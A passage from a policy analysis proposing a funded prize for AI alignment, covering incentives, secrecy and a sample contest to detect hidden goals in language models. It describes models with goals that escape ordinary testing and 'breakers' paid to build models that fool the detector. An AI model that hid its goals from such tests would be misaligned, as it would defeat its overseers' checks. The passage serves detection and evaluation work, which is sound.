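**The reward for solving alignment is already very large.** A company that could prove its AI was safe would probably attract customers and avoid restrictive laws. Anthropic's investors have valued it at nearly $1 trillion, so a $1 billion prize would add only about 0.1% to its value. Rethink Priorities also points out that people who already work on alignment think the world is in danger, and may be unable to work much harder. But a university researcher who publishes a solution gets little of its commercial value, so a prize makes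 more difference to outsiders, although one of Rethink Priorities' staff doubted that the best outsiders would change fields for money.

**Outsiders lack computing power and access to models**, which is a serious objection to a prize that pays only at the end. Entry grants and free computing would partly answer this objection, and the organisers could supply test models for everyone to study. But a method that works on those models might fail on a frontier company's newest system. Before paying the full prize, the organisers would need at least one company to let them try the method on an unreleased model in a secure facility.

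**Secrecy slows progress.** A team that is close to winning has a reason to hide its results, including its failures. Delaney proposes smaller prizes for partial results and promising failures, on condition that the teams share them. Each payment has to be worth more than the team expects to gain from secrecy. A team that believes a secret raises its chance of winning $80 million by five percentage points would want at least $4 million to reveal it. The organisers could also reserve part of the grand prize for teams whose published work the winner used.

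**A false winner could make a dangerous release look safe.** A company under pressure to launch a model could announce that it used the method that "solved alignment". Given the error rates above, that claim might well be false. Rethink Priorities adds that a badly designed contest could damage the whole field's reputation. The organisers could forbid winners to describe a model as proven safe, but they couldn't control what the press or politicians said. A narrow prize, such as one for detecting a single kind of fault, is a better defence because a company could claim much less from winning it.

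### A sample specification

A full solution to alignment is hard to define and recognise, so a funder could offer a smaller prize for one measurable part of the problem. For example, a competition costing $200 million over six years could reward software that can tell whether a large language model has a hidden goal, meaning one that its developers didn't intend and that doesn't show in ordinary testing.

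The final test would use 200 models, 20 of them with hidden goals. Entrants would know neither number. Three separate groups would make the models, using methods they didn't share with each other, and at least five of the hidden goals would have to arise without anyone planting them. To pass, the software would have to find at least 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag no more than two of the other 180.

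A tool that finds only 75% of hidden goals would have about a 9% chance of finding at least 18 of 20. The test would therefore have two rounds, each with new models, to reduce the chance of such a tool passing to less than 1%. Breakers would then have six months to build a model that fooled the tool. Nine judges, drawn at random from a published list, would decide only whether the breakers' model was a fair test, whether anyone had cheated and whether a second laboratory could repeat the result.

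| Part of the purse | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Entry grants | $40M | $500,000 each for 80 teams, after a short check that they can do the work |
| Milestone awards | $50M | Ten awards of $5M for success on smaller models or for valuable partial results, paid after publication |
| Grand prize | $80M | Half on winning, and half two years later if the software works on newer models |
| Testing | $30M | Test models, computing power, judges and rewards for breakers |

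Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone wins the grand prize, and that the 80 teams are equally good. Each team's expected share of the grand prize is then $200,000. If the organisers pay all the milestone awards, each team can also expect $625,000 from those, in addition to its $500,000 grant. The smaller payments therefore matter far more to an average team than the grand prize does. But a team with private reasons to think it has a 10% chance of winning would value the grand prize at $8 million, and a grantmaker might overlook such a team.

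The first year of a levy could fund the whole $200 million prize. A 1% levy on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would raise about $1.08 billion a year at their third-quarter pace, so the prize would take 18.5% of one year's proceeds and leave $880 million for grants and reserves. The first year is a good time to set the money aside, because a new levy fund would probably have more money than it could give out well. A 0.1% levy would raise only $108 million a year, so a $50 million prize would suit it better.

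The law should move the $200 million into escrow automatically, so that legislators don't have to approve it again each year. A trustee could keep it in short-term government bonds, which at 4% interest would earn about $8 million in the first year. That could pay for more testing. Companies that pay the levy would have no vote on the target or the judges, but the law could require them to provide models for the later rounds. If nobody won after six years, the remaining money would go to alignment grants, because returning it to the companies would give them a reason to hope that everyone failed.
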